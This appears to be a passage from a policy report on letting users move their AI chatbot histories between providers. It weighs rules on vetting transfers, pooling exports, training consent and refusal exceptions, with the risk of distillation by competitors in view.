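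The Data Transfer Initiative is mainly worried about the safety of users' data. It says people already give OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to their files and passwords, which it calls "a wildly insecure path". Anthropic, by contrast, fears that competitors will use distillation to copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards. A company could store chats securely, obtain proper consent and still train a dangerous model on them. To address Anthropic's concern, the registry would also have to cover training and safety testing, but the Data Transfer Initiative treats rules on training data as a separate issue.

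Vetting would also miss most current transfers. The switch to Gemini currently uses a downloaded file, so the registry wouldn't affect it. If direct transfers became common, the user would gain some protection but might have to wait for a small new service to pass its checks. The programmer publishes her logs for everyone, so there is no single recipient to vet. A buyer that failed the checks could still ask its 100,000 sellers to download their exports and upload them to its website.

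Vetting by one independent reviewer would cost a start-up less than separate reviews by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because the start-up could show the same result to every provider. Separate reviews would also let each company judge its own rivals.

### Limiting large pools

A rule could leave individual transfers alone and restrict only the training of models on many people's exports. If the limit were 1,000 people, with 120 usable exchanges each, a recipient could train on 120,000 exchanges. That is fewer than DeepSeek obtained in its campaign, the smallest in Anthropic's February report. The company with 100,000 exports would be far over the limit. Even if it complied, it could still copy ChatGPT's conversational style, because LMSYS's student models learned most of that style from 3,000 conversations, far fewer than 1,000 people could supply.

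The rule would have to count the exports a company trains on, not the exports it buys. Otherwise, Google could pool the histories of everyone who switched to Gemini, while a start-up with few customers couldn't buy the same data. The rule would also have to count related companies together, since a buyer could otherwise divide its purchases among 100 subsidiaries. Anthropic's account of a shell company that MiniMax used to collect conversations suggests that this is plausible.

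The Data Act is more favourable to pooling. Its preamble supports intermediaries that combine users' data for machine learning, as long as users control whether they take part and on what commercial terms. But companies designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act can't receive data through the Data Act's new right or pay users to send it to them. A similar rule for chat histories would stop Google from building a huge pool, but it would also stop people from taking their history to one of the most popular assistants.

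The programmer could still donate her logs, but a collection such as SWE-chat might eventually exceed the limit. An exemption for research would help, though companies could also download any dataset that researchers made public. The ChatGPT Data Collective would presumably oppose any limit, because it exists to pool members' exports.

### Adding no new limit

Contracts, copyright and privacy law would still apply without a new rule. The person switching would keep everything, under terms that may allow training by default. The programmer could publish her logs, and the company could buy the exports if it accepted the risk of a dispute with OpenAI and handled other people's personal data lawfully.

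Open-data projects such as Trace Commons and DataClaw prefer this freedom. If users own the replies, as OpenAI's terms say, letting them give those replies away seems reasonable. The argument is strongest for work the user planned to publish anyway, such as a session on an open-source project, and weaker when the chats contain a client's code or a friend's secrets.

Researchers also have reasons to want people to donate complete conversation histories. For example, an export without the chatbot's replies would be useless to a researcher studying how chatbots respond to people in a mental-health crisis. *Beyond Competition*, a paper from a New York University research centre, argues that policymakers should design portability to support research on the effects of digital platforms. Data Transfer Initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) also lists donation for research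 among the uses that portability should make possible.

A publisher can also allow research but not training, as the French government's chatbot comparison site does with proprietary models' replies. Such conditions are easier to apply when people have to register before downloading a dataset.

| Option | One person switches to Gemini | A programmer publishes coding logs | A company buys 100,000 exports |
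|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the AI's replies | Loses the answers | No effect; the logs are on her disk | Gets questions but can't imitate the replies |
| Move only a summary | Keeps preferences, loses conversations | No effect | Gets profiles with almost no value for distillation |
| Ban training of competing models | Keeps everything; Google can't train on the replies | May publish for research, not to train competitors | Can't train a rival chatbot on the replies |
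| Require separate consent for training | Keeps everything and decides about training | Gives consent when she publishes | May train if the sellers agree |
| Vet direct transfers | No effect on downloads; safer direct transfers | No effect | Little effect; sellers can download the files |
| Limit large pools | Keeps everything; Google can train on only a limited number of imports | May donate; large collections need an exemption | Can train on only a small fraction |
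| Add no new limit | Keeps everything; training may be the default | May publish | May buy and train, subject to other law |

Requiring separate consent for training and limiting large pools of exports would cover most of these cases. The user could switch without losing anything, the programmer could donate, and the company couldn't train on all 100,000 exports just by paying for them. The main drawback is that regulators would have to inspect training data, which they rarely do now.

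### How an exception could lock users in

A rule that let providers refuse a transfer whenever the recipient could use it for distillation would be simpler, and providers might prefer it, but it would let them block transfers to the services users are most likely to switch to. Almost any reply can serve as a training example, and nearly every company that offers a general assistant also trains models. OpenAI could therefore refuse to send a user's history to Google, Anthropic or Meta, while still sending it to a meal-planning app.

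Riley argues that switching assistants already becomes less appealing as they learn more about their users, unless users can take their personal data with them. He saw no significant lock-in in 2025, but he expected these expensive services to face pressure to earn a return. In *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data* (2025), he adds that regulators should step in if companies begin to lock up the data.

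A provider could obstruct transfers without refusing them outright. It could make users wait longer for their files, remove all code as a precaution, or require costly audits from every recipient. It could also charge for each transfer, as American banks want to do. An awkward file format would be less of an obstacle than it once was, since the Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* suggests that AI services may be able to import data in any format. Some of these measures could have a genuine security purpose, but an outsider would struggle to tell which. The measures could also make users less safe if people who couldn't get a normal export gave an AI agent their password and told it to copy everything.

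The Data Act's treatment of trade secrets is a better model for an exception. A manufacturer can't normally refuse to share data just because it contains a trade secret. It first has to try to agree on ways to keep the secret confidential. To refuse after that, it has to show that sharing the specific data is highly likely to cause serious economic damage, give its reasons in writing and notify a public authority. The user can challenge the refusal. These exceptions also leave the GDPR's portability right intact.

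Under a similar test, OpenAI could almost never refuse to release one person's chat history, because no single history could do it serious economic damage. The same would apply to the 100,000 people who sell their exports, since each requests their own data. A rule against that purchase would therefore have to restrict what the buyer does with the files rather than restrict the downloads.
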